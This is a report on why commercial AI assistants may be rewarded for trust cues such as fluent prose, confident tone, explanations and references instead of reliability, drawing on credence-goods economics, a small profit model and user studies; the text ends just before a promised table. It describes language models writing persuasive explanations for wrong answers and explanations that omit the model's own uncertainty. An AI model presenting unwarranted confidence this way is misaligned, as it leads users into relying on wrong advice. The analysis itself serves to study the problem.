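# AI Products That Seem Trustworthy and AI Products That Are Reliable: What Commercial Incentives Reward

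## What trust, trustworthiness and reliability mean for an AI product

An AI assistant is a program that answers or acts on requests made in ordinary language. Companies sell access to assistants to the public and to other businesses. Most buyers want correct answers, but correctness is the quality they find hardest to judge. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied the gap between how good a system is and how good people think it is. They often use the same words in different senses. "Trust", for example, can mean a belief, a feeling or an action.

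Suppose a landlady wants help with tenancy law and tries two AI assistants. One writes fluent, well-organized answers that name the statute and explain the reasoning. The other replies in a line or two. If a panel of lawyers marked 100 answers from each, it would find 12 mistakes in the fluent assistant's answers and 4 in the other's. The landlady has no lawyers to check the answers and doesn't know enough law to check them herself, so she subscribes to the fluent assistant.

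### Belief, attitude and behaviour

The figures of 88 and 96 right answers in 100 describe the assistants' *reliability*, which is how often a system gives correct or safe results on the tasks people use it for. A system's reliability therefore depends on what it is used for. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of melanomas on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two patients both require 90% accuracy, the classifier meets that standard for the patient with light skin but not for the patient with dark skin.

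Schlicker and colleagues distinguish between a system's actual and perceived trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which the system meets a given person's standards for a given task. It includes ability, good intentions and sound principles, such as those for handling private data. Reliability is therefore only one part of it, though the largest part for someone who wants legal answers. Nobody observes actual trustworthiness directly, and even the developer sees only results on a sample of cases. Perceived trustworthiness is how reliable and well-intentioned a user judges the system to be, rightly or wrongly. The landlady rates the fluent assistant higher, but she is mistaken about its reliability.

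*Trust*, in the definition that Schlicker and colleagues take from organisational psychology, is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *Reliance* is behaviour. The landlady trusts the assistant when she is ready to serve a notice on its word, and she relies on it when she serves the notice. People often do one without the other. A person may trust a system but still do the job by hand because a mistake would be too serious, or may follow a system only because time is short. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, adds the case of someone who has little trust in a system but has to use it. We therefore cannot conclude from a survey in which people express trust that they act on what the assistant tells them, or infer trust from heavy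 use.

Some philosophers object that nobody can properly trust a machine, since trust involves beliefs about the other party's motives and a machine has none. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) reply in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that users trust both the assistant and the company that built it, and that the company certainly has interests, which may not match the user's. This seems the right way to frame the question for a commercial product. The landlady is relying on the assistant's knowledge of tenancy law and also on its maker's reasons for building it the way it did.

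### From cue to decision

She has to rely on *trust cues*, which are visible features, such as fluency, confidence, an explanation or a logo, from which users infer reliability. The statute that the fluent assistant names is one such cue. Schlicker and colleagues adapt a model of how people judge strangers' personalities. In the adapted model, a user can judge accurately only if a cue is relevant (it correlates with the quality being judged) and available, and the user notices it and gives it the right weight.

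The landlady's assessment can go wrong at every point. An error rate on tenancy questions would be highly relevant, but she has no access to one. Facts about the training data might be behind a link that she never sees. A brand's popularity is a weak guide, and a human-like manner may be no guide, since a designer can give it to any system, whatever the system can do. Users still give that manner a lot of weight, and Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that human-like behaviour can even make up for low reliability in users' eyes. Schlicker and colleagues report that a small sample of personal experience affects lay people's judgments more than results from large-scale testing do, and that an early error affects them more than the same error later.

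None of this means the landlady was careless, because a judgment can be justified by every available cue and still be inaccurate. When that happens, the remedy is to change what the seller makes visible.

She can then make two kinds of mistake. *Overreliance* is accepting AI advice that is wrong, as when she keeps a tenant's deposit because the fluent assistant mistakenly told her she could. *Underreliance* is rejecting advice that is correct, as when she ignores the curt assistant's correct one-line warning because it gave no reasons. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so she would follow the fluent assistant's 88 good answers and reject its 12 bad ones.

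Appropriate reliance is a demanding standard because it requires people to tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis note that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results but is only complying. Agreement with the system isn't good evidence of appropriate reliance either, since the person may have held the same view before asking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to record people's answers before and after they see the advice and count how often they switch. Few studies measure appropriate reliance objectively. Raees and Papangelis found 22 that did, from 729 search results. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven of them, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

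Complaints about AI products usually pay too little attention to underreliance. If the landlady rejects 30 of the curt assistant's 96 right answers because they look too brief, she acts on 66 right answers. If she accepts everything from the fluent assistant, she acts on 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Which is worse depends on how much harm a mistake would do her. A feature that leads people to accept a reliable system's output is valuable, but it becomes a problem when a seller can add it without making the system reliable.

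*Calibration* is the match between an assistant's stated or perceived confidence and how often its answers are correct. For example, when a calibrated assistant marks answers "90% sure", nine in ten of them are right. If a landlady believes a fluent assistant is right 98 times in 100 and it is right only 88 times, her confidence is ten points too high.

Finally, *verification cost* is the time, money or skill that a user needs to check whether an answer is right. Running a short program takes seconds, but having a solicitor check a tenancy clause may cost more than the clause is worth. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use verification cost to explain why AI products for chat, images and short pieces of code caught on early. They argue that people can verify all three in seconds. This seems doubtful for chat, because a reader can tell in seconds whether an answer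 reads well, but for many questions can't tell as quickly whether it is correct.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify products by when, if ever, the buyer learns their quality. The classification goes back to Phillip Nelson, who separated search goods from experience goods in 1970. A buyer can judge a search good by inspecting it before buying; *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as the example. The buyer learns the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

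The same assistant can be a search good, an experience good or a credence good, depending on the request. A programmer who asks for a function can test it before using it, so for that purpose the assistant is close to a search good. A shopkeeper who asks for a forecast of next month's sales can check it when the month ends, which makes it an experience good, although it may take a year of forecasts to tell skill from luck. The answer to the landlady's legal question is a credence good. If the tenant moves out without a dispute, the advice may have been correct, or the tenant may not have known his rights. Much medical advice is also a credence good, because most minor complaints clear up whatever the patient does.

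The boundaries also depend on the user and the kind of fault. A lawyer could check in minutes the answer that the landlady cannot check at all, and code that passes its tests can still have a security hole that surfaces years later or never. Since people usually subscribe to an assistant rather than to a single answer, they may carry an impression from tasks they can check over to tasks they cannot. They then treat good code as a trust cue for legal advice. The cue's relevance depends on whether assistants that are reliable at coding also tend to be reliable at legal advice, which the user cannot know.

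Credence goods matter here because the seller knows more about the product's quality than the buyer, which is called *information asymmetry*. Its consequences are well documented in older markets. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a doctor's relative. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) cites a field experiment with taxis in Athens, where drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

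A dishonest mechanic knows that the car did not need the part, but an AI company usually does not know which of its answers to the landlady are wrong, so it cannot cheat her in the same way. It does know more than she does about how the product performs overall, because it has test results, complaint records and the details of training, and it chooses what to publish. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, accuse the large AI firms of disclosing selectively, and of marketing their systems as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for failures. A company that spends its next million on presentation instead of accuracy can leave buyers with a *lemon* without deceiving them about any single answer. Economists use the word for a low-quality product that buyers cannot tell from a good one before purchase.

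### The claim, and what would refute it

This report examines the claim that when buyers cannot easily judge reliability, revenue follows trust cues more closely than it follows reliability. For the claim to hold, a cue must make a product seem more trustworthy, that impression must change what people use or buy, and the change must earn the firm more than the same effort put into accuracy would have. Proof that people misjudge AI systems would establish only the first condition. The claim also fails if users notice errors, if reputations spread, or if the cues track reliability.

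Many users say they check AI output. In the survey behind *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% said they always verify factual content and 51.6% said they always verify numbers. Several described checking as a habit unrelated to suspicion. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported only moderate double-checking, and 38.9% said high stakes prompted them to do it. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

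Observed use of references looks weaker still. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants and recorded how they used the references. On the assistant with the most engagement, students clicked references about 12% of the time. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The study is limited evidence because it covered only 12 students, questions about autumn leaves, and systems from July 2025. People can also check an answer without opening its references, and searching elsewhere online was among the most common methods in *When Should I Trust This?*.

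There is less evidence that users check a product's answers when those answers are credence goods. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used a chatbot for a real legal problem of their own. Only 17.3% mentioned checking the advice against another model, a legal source or a professional. The true share could be higher, since some people may have checked without mentioning it. But Owens and colleagues also give a reason to expect little checking. These users lacked the expertise to judge whether the advice was correct, so they judged whether it looked like a lawyer's work and whether it reassured them. Clients of a licensed lawyer don't have to judge the advice themselves, because the lawyer is licensed and liable for it, but chatbot users have no such protection.

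The people who do check could still protect everyone else if others learn what they find. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives some reason to think that such a group exists, since whether participants verified a chatbot's answer depended mainly on their own tendency to check and much less on the context. Schlicker and colleagues describe how one person's assessment becomes a cue for the next through reviews, certificates and remarks to colleagues. These channels also spread mistakes, as well as assessments based on standards that the listener may not share. In 30 of the threads that Owens and colleagues studied, users asked the forum about the chatbot's advice while they could still change course. This is a small-scale example of reputation, which can only warn people about errors that somebody has caught.

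Economic theory does not settle whether competition keeps sellers of credence goods honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that it can under a few conditions, one of which is that buyers can verify what they received or the seller is liable for inadequate service. Chiu and Karni find no equilibrium free of fraud in a model where customers differ in patience and in the cost of seeking a second opinion.

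Finally, cues may be better guides than critics allow. A company able to train a model that writes well may also be able to train one that makes fewer mistakes. If so, the landlady's preference for fluency was reasonable, even though it turned out badly. Ouyang and Narechania's data lend this some support. ChatGPT supplied 9.5 references per answer and scored 15.48 out of 20 for their quality, while Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS supplied 4.0 and scored 11.65. A user who simply counted references would have ranked the two correctly, at least on source quality. Claude's references were also good, but it returned exactly ten every time, which Ouyang and Narechania take to be a limit fixed in the software. A weaker product could quickly adopt the same number, so how long a cue stays informative depends on how hard it is for an unreliable seller to copy.

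## Why a firm can profit more from looking reliable than from being reliable

The company that makes the landlady's fluent assistant has a limited budget for improving it. It could spend the money on getting more answers right, or on smoother prose, a more confident tone and longer lists of references. Which is more profitable depends on what customers can see. The small model below, made for this report, illustrates how, with numbers that do not describe any real company.

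### A firm with two things to improve

Let r stand for the product's reliability and c for the quality of its trust cues. Both measure improvement over the most basic version the firm could sell, so r = 0.16 does not mean that 16% of the answers are right. Demand for the product is

v·r + (1 − v)·c

where v is the weight of the errors that users notice. If v = 1, users see every error and ignore presentation. If v = 0, they choose on presentation alone. The firm earns a margin m on each unit of demand. Improvements get more expensive as they go on, and cost ½k·r² for reliability and ½k·c² for cues. The firm's profit is therefore

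m[v·r + (1 − v)·c] − ½k·r² − ½k·c²

A little more reliability earns the firm mv and costs it kr. It keeps improving until the two are equal, which gives r = mv/k. The same reasoning for cues gives c = m(1 − v)/k. With m = 1 and k = 1.25, the firm makes these choices:

| Weight of noticed errors (v) | Reliability (r) | Cue quality (c) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.272 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
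| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.272 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.400 |

When noticed errors carry a weight of 0.2, the firm supplies a cue quality of 0.64 and a reliability of 0.16. If users could fully see quality, it would supply a reliability of 0.8, five times as much. The firm can arrive at 0.64 and 0.16 by following its sales figures, without intending to mislead anyone. A more scrupulous rival in the same market that chose r = 0.64 and c = 0.16 would spend the same amount, sell less than half as much (0.256 against 0.544) and lose money.

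The profit column suggests why a firm might not want to make its errors easier to see. If the firm in the first row published error rates that raised v from 0.2 to 0.5, its profit would fall from 0.272 to 0.200. Publishing them would increase its profit only if v rose above 0.8. This result depends on the demand formula's assumption that any attention users give to errors comes out of the attention they give to cues.

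The model also assumes that reliability and cues cost the same to improve. This favors reliability, because making a product sound more confident probably costs much less than reducing its mistakes. If cues cost a tenth as much to improve, a firm facing v = 0.5 would supply ten times as much cue quality as reliability, even though users gave errors and presentation equal weight. The model leaves out rivals, repeat business and liability for harm caused by errors.

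### Where the reward for reliability goes

In the first row of the table, the firm collects only a fifth of what an improvement in reliability would earn if users could see it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) argues that buyers who cannot judge an individual item rely on what they know about items of that kind, so "returns for good quality accrue mainly to the entire group" of sellers. If the landlady's opinion of any one assistant is mostly her opinion of assistants in general, a company that halves its error rate improves its competitors' sales along with its own, and a company that lets its error rate rise bears only part of the resulting loss in sales.

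Akerlof's best-known result is that such a market can disappear. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they all have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then won't sell. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

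AI assistants are in no danger of vanishing like this, because even a basic one is useful for many tasks and users can judge some of its work. But Akerlof also points out that dishonesty prevents honest business, in addition to losing cheated buyers their money, and this does apply to AI assistants. The curt assistant's maker may close for lack of customers. A landlady who lost a deposit dispute after following an assistant's advice may refuse to believe any assistant again, including one that is right.

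Unlike the used-car owners in Akerlof's model, an AI company can change the quality of what it sells, because it decides what its engineers work on. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies how a worker divides effort among several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. Tying pay to the measured duties draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose salary depends on test results, for example, will spend less time on whatever the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a flat salary can be better than a bonus for the measurable duties. Customers of AI assistants are in the employer's position, and when they subscribe to the product whose answers read best, their payments act as a bonus for making answers read well.

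The table above assumes that work on cues does not raise the cost of work on reliability. Holmström and Milgrom's workers have a single stock of time and attention, and much of an AI company's work may be similar, because the same engineers and training runs serve both purposes. Suppose the two compete for the same resources, so that the cost is ½k(r + c)². At v = 0.2 the firm still chooses c = 0.64, but r falls to zero, because an hour spent on cues always earns four times as much as an hour spent on reliability. The firm would switch entirely to reliability once v passed 0.5. Real companies presumably lie somewhere between these two cases.

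### When a cue carries information

None of this would hurt users much if the best-presented product were also the most reliable. In 1973, Michael Spence used the example of education to work out when a visible feature can serve as evidence of a hidden one. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote for the Nobel prize that Spence shared with Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, explains his argument. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see a degree. Spence assumes that studying does not raise productivity and that it takes productive people less effort. Say a degree raises lifetime pay by 100, and the effort of getting one is equivalent to losing 60 in pay for a productive person and 140 for an unproductive person. Only productive people will then study, so employers are right to pay graduates more, even though studying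 did not make them more productive.

The Academy says that signalling can succeed only if its cost "differs sufficiently" among the senders. If a degree cost everyone 60, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

Fluent, detailed writing on a technical subject used to be a fairly good sign of knowledge, because it was much harder to produce without that knowledge. A solicitor could write a clear page on tenancy deposits in half an hour. Somebody who knew no law would have needed days, and their ignorance would probably still have shown. A language model learns to write by predicting text, and it can produce a well-formed paragraph about a statute as easily when it has the statute wrong as when it has it right, so readers can no longer use fluency to tell its good answers from its bad ones. For a time, fluency may still have helped them tell good models from bad ones,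 since the weaker models also wrote worse, but that ended once every company could offer good prose at almost no extra cost.

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) adds that an AI assistant delivers the product and the signal of its quality in the same output. An employer can compare a job applicant's degree with the work the applicant later does, but a chatbot's confident paragraph is both the advice and the advertisement for it. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that take the sender no effort or expense. Hila argues that it dilutes any evidence of quality in an answer that was harder to produce, which leaves the user to check the answer.

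Cues can still be informative if companies differ in overall competence. Suppose one firm finds everything easier (k = 1) than another does (k = 2). At v = 0.2, the abler firm chooses r = 0.2 and c = 0.8, and the other chooses r = 0.1 and c = 0.4. A customer who picks the better-looking product also gets the more reliable one, although both firms would be more reliable if errors were easier to see. This case supports the landlady's preference for fluency. But if the firms are equally able and differ in their customers, the better-looking product is the less reliable one. A firm whose customers rarely notice errors (v = 0.2) chooses more polish and less reliability than one whose customers notice more (v = 0.5). Someone comparing two products from the outside usually can't tell which situation they are in.

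A classic argument, from work by Grossman and by Milgrom, predicts that reliable firms will prove they are reliable, but Hila argues that it fails for AI. In the classic argument, the best firm publishes its results. Buyers then think less of the firms that stay silent, so the best of those publishes too, and this continues until only the worst firm has anything to gain from silence. Hila argues that AI companies can raise usage more easily through cues and flattery than through evidence that users could check, and that the incentive to use cues and flattery grows as more people use AI.

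Hila supports this claim about companies by argument and does not test it. The paper's formal work concerns users, and the part most relevant to the model here is an account of how v might fall over time. Users who mainly want a lot of output accept fluent answers, discover errors late and punish them weakly. Careful users are then slower than everyone else, so they start delegating too. Hila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Meanwhile, people may lose the skill to spot errors. Hila says the trouble arises where users have many similar products to choose from, but this step seems weak because a wide choice also makes it easier for a dissatisfied user to leave.

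### Repeat customers, expert buyers and advertising

The threat of losing customers is an old answer to the lemons problem. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what stops a firm from charging a high price and delivering poor quality when no court will enforce the promise. They answered that a price above cost can stop it. A firm that earns a steady premium from returning customers will cheat only if that pays more than all the future premiums together, so buyers who pay the premium are in effect paying for honesty. Spending on a brand has a similar effect, because a name or logo loses its value once customers stop trusting it. On this view, a well-known brand is a reasonable trust cue because its owner has more to lose.

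In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) apply this logic to companies that buy answers from AI models and resell them. Each company chooses a model, a price and how much effort to put into checking answers before passing them on. Users cannot see that effort, but they notice if an answer contains a hallucination (something the model has made up) and leave for good. Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that a company that places no value on future business does no checking. When future business matters enough to sustain the market, checking rises with the share of customers for whom a mistake would be very harmful, so they expect more careful and more expensive services in law and medicine.

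In the paper's numerical example, the cheaper of two models hallucinates in 20% of answers. The company's checking effort levels off at 1.97, which cuts the rate to about 5% by the paper's formula (below 2% according to the text). Checking costs the company about 0.49 per period, and the company would do better to skip it unless it also earned a markup of about 0.33. The resulting price is 0.87, and since a correct answer is worth 1 to the less demanding users, they are close to leaving. When more than about a quarter of customers are highly sensitive to errors, the company does better to pay for a model that hallucinates in 13% of answers.

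This calculation assumes that users notice every hallucination. A programmer notices when code crashes, but the landlady often would not notice a wrong answer. If users noticed only one hallucination in five, a company that skipped its checks would lose far fewer customers. Under the same formulas, the markup needed to keep the company honest would triple to about 1.02. The less demanding users would not pay that, because it is more than a correct answer is worth to them. Reputation therefore works best where users can already judge quality fairly easily.

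Expert buyers can make reliability more visible. A law firm buying assistants for 5,000 employees can afford to have specialists mark a sample of answers, and it can switch suppliers. Other customers may benefit too. Suppose half the demand in the model comes from experts who see quality perfectly and half from people with v = 0.2. The average weight is then 0.6, and the AI company chooses a reliability of 0.48 for everyone, three times what it would choose if it served only the second group. This protection disappears if the company sells the two groups different versions. It also covers only the work that experts check, so a company that competes hard for programmers may make its product's code more reliable without improving its tenancy advice.

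Advertising can also signal quality even when its content is uninformative, as Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*. Suppose each customer brings in 10 a month, and a good product keeps new customers for ten months while a bad one loses them after the first. The good product earns 100 per customer and the bad one earns 10, so a launch campaign that costs 50 per new customer is profitable only for the good product. Buyers can therefore infer quality from the expense of the campaign, whatever its content. This meets Spence's condition again, because repeat sales create the difference in cost. But a company whose customers never discover that its legal advice was wrong keeps them as long as an honest competitor does, so it can afford the same campaign.

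### When accuracy is visible and still does not pay

Two recent models of competition between AI firms assume that users can see quality perfectly, which helps separate the effects of hidden quality from those of ordinary competition. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) describes two firms that publish their error rates and compete on price. Each product makes both false positives and false negatives, and customers who mind one more mind the other less.

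Suppose two firms each sell a program that looks for melanoma. The first firm's program raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless moles and misses 20% of melanomas. The second firm's raises fewer false alarms (10%) but misses more melanomas (30%). In Kumar's formulas, both firms charge a price of 0.10 and split the market evenly, so each has revenue of 0.05. If the first firm then cuts its false alarms from 20% to 15%, its market share rises to 56%. But because the two products are now more alike, the firms compete harder on price, and the first firm's revenue falls to about 0.046. If it instead cuts missed melanomas, where it is already ahead, from 20% to 15%, its revenue rises to about 0.071.

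A firm can therefore lose money by becoming more accurate, even with perfectly informed customers. Kumar finds that customers would gain from the unprofitable improvement and lose from the profitable one, because it raises both firms' prices. The result holds only if customers disagree about which mistake is worse. If all customers weigh the two kinds of mistake in the same proportion, the firm with fewer total errors charges twice as much as its rival. Kumar also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms and that producing the model costs nothing.

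*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) models a market without prices, in which each user picks a firm whose prediction is correct for that user, choosing at random if several are. A firm therefore gains from being right where others are wrong. Suppose a rival is right for 80% of users. A firm that is right for the same 80% gets half of them, or 40% of the market. If it is right for only 75%, but these include the 20% whom the rival fails, it gets 47.5%. Competition still helps users in this model. In simulations, the share of users for whom at least one firm is accurate quickly reaches its maximum with only a few firms. Users benefit because they can find a firm that is right for them, which the landlady cannot do.

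### Can people judge an algorithm by using it?

The models reach different conclusions mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what users notice. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, directly tested what users notice. They recruited 1,263 people online and showed each person 16 pictures containing between 942 and 3,084 dots. Participants had 60 seconds for each picture, which was too little time to count the dots. They guessed the number, saw an algorithm's estimate and then guessed again, earning up to 15 cents a guess depending on how close they came.

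The algorithm counted the dots in three small patches and scaled up the result. All three patches came from the edges of the picture, where the dots were sparser, so its estimate was always too low. In the first round, the true number was roughly 1,600 and the algorithm's estimate was about 600. One group received only the estimates. A second also saw an explanation of the method, with the patches marked on the picture. A third learned the true number after each round, and a fourth received both the explanation and the true numbers.

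People who received only the estimates did not learn to distrust them. In all 16 rounds, their second guesses were closer to the algorithm's estimate than their first guesses were. This was reasonable for some participants, because the average first guess in round one was only about 400, even further from the truth than the algorithm's estimate. But participants whose first guess lay between the algorithm's estimate and the true number also moved towards the algorithm's estimate, and so away from the right answer. Biermann and colleagues concluded that the advice was a credence good for these participants.

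The table converts the study's average distances from logarithms into factors. A factor of 2 means that a typical second guess was twice or half the number it was compared with.

| What participants received | Distance from the algorithm's estimate | Distance from the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| True number after each round | 2.0 | 1.6 |
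| Both | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The explanation made people follow the algorithm less, which suggests that many of them saw something was wrong with it, but their guesses still got worse. To correct an estimate, a person has to know how far off it is, in which direction, and whether their own guess is better. Learning the true number helped a great deal, though this may be because the last true number gave people a good starting point for the next guess, not because they came to understand the algorithm. People did about as well with both the explanation and the true numbers as they did with neither.

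*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a later version of the study, concludes more cautiously that the explanation did not improve performance and possibly hurt it. Some participants had entered absurdly low numbers, including zero, and more participants did so after reading the explanation. Excluding guesses below 100 reduced the harm considerably, though it remained statistically significant (p = 0.047). The paper also moves the claim about credence goods to an appendix, because that claim depends so heavily on the task.

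The first version could not show whether people can tell good algorithms from bad ones, because everyone had the same biased algorithm. The later version comes closer by adding a group of 302 people. In half of their pictures the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm's estimates accurate. These participants had both the explanation and the true number after each round, and they followed the algorithm more closely when it was accurate. Seeing it do well on the even pictures did not make them trust it more on the others. People can apparently learn when to rely on an algorithm if they understand its method and find out the right answers. The landlady might get an explanation, but nobody tells her after each question what the law was. Biermann and colleagues point out that an employer who asks staff whether their AI tool is any good has much the same problem, unless the staff learn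 how their decisions turned out.

In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants paid for advice on forecasting stock prices from an algorithm, financial experts or other participants. They offered the most for the algorithm's advice, although its forecasts were no better than the others, and they paid more than the advice earned them. The label "algorithm" seems to have made them trust the advice more, and such a label costs a seller almost nothing to provide.

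## Explanations that raise trust without raising accuracy

The most visible difference between the landlady's two assistants is that one gives reasons. An *explanation* here means the supporting detail that comes with an answer, such as the name of a statute or the steps of a calculation. It does not have to describe how the model reached the answer.

A language model can explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a paragraph of reasons each time. The presence of an explanation is therefore as weak a sign that the answer is correct as fluent prose is.

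### How an explanation can mislead

Suppose the fluent assistant's mistaken advice about keeping the tenant's deposit comes with two paragraphs of reasons. The landlady cannot test the reasons, but she takes their presence as a sign of competence, so she doesn't look up the rule or ask a follow-up question. She now trusts the assistant more without knowing any more about deposits, which makes her more willing to accept whatever it tells her, right or wrong.

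There is some evidence for each step. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people rated a system as more reliable and competent once it gave explanations. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong. The share of cases in which they wanted to ask one fell from 71% to 28% for correct answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong answers.

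Many people also misunderstand what an explanation describes. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed.

People can rely too little on an assistant when it doesn't explain itself. In the main experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the assistant because it gave no reasons.

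In principle, explanations could have the opposite effect and expose mistakes. If the fluent assistant cited a rule about shops, the landlady might notice that it didn't apply to her flat. Researchers began testing which effect is stronger well before chatbots became common.

### Early experiments

In the first test of empty reasons, Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to go ahead of people queuing for a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

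*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones, such as the claim that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". None of the people without explanations chose the salad, but four in each of the other groups did. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones.

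With only ten people in each group, the results are suggestive at most. The "empty" explanations also had some content. One promised the best result from the recommended meal, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

A poor explanation can also lower trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI had made its prediction were less likely to follow its advice. Participants tended to stick with their own intuitions, which a landlady with a legal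 question may not have.

Higher trust does not by itself mean worse decisions, and three studies published in 2021 looked at decisions directly. Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including judging the sentiment of a text and answering questions from the American law-school admission test. Equal accuracy makes the test fairer, because when an AI is much better than people, anything that makes them follow it will raise their scores. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that people did no better with explanations than with the AI's answers alone. They followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, even if a human had written the explanations.

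The second study, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, compared a model whose workings people could see with one whose workings were hidden. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who could see the workings were worse at spotting the model's mistakes, probably because they had too much to take in. Transparency can therefore impair judgment without raising trust.

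In the third, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had people estimate calories from photographs of food with help from an AI that listed the ingredients. The researchers tried to make people think harder, for example by making them wait before the explanation appeared. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance but also made people accept less of the correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that let its users choose would have dropped the most effective designs.

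### Explanations from language models

A company can have its language model write explanations of any length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether length alone affects people's confidence. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, because the study deliberately included many on which they were unsure.

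For 179 of the participants, the explanations came in three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were least confident in answers without reasons, more confident in those with short explanations, and most confident in those with long explanations.

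Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 57% with no explanation and 54% with long explanations, and the statistical evidence favored no real difference between the two.

The models' ordinary explanations did little better, at 59% to 60%. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%, so the explanations left out useful information the models had about their likely mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that one cause is *preference training*, in which developers train a model on human judgments of which of two answers is better. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers.

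Kim and colleagues asked 308 participants eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

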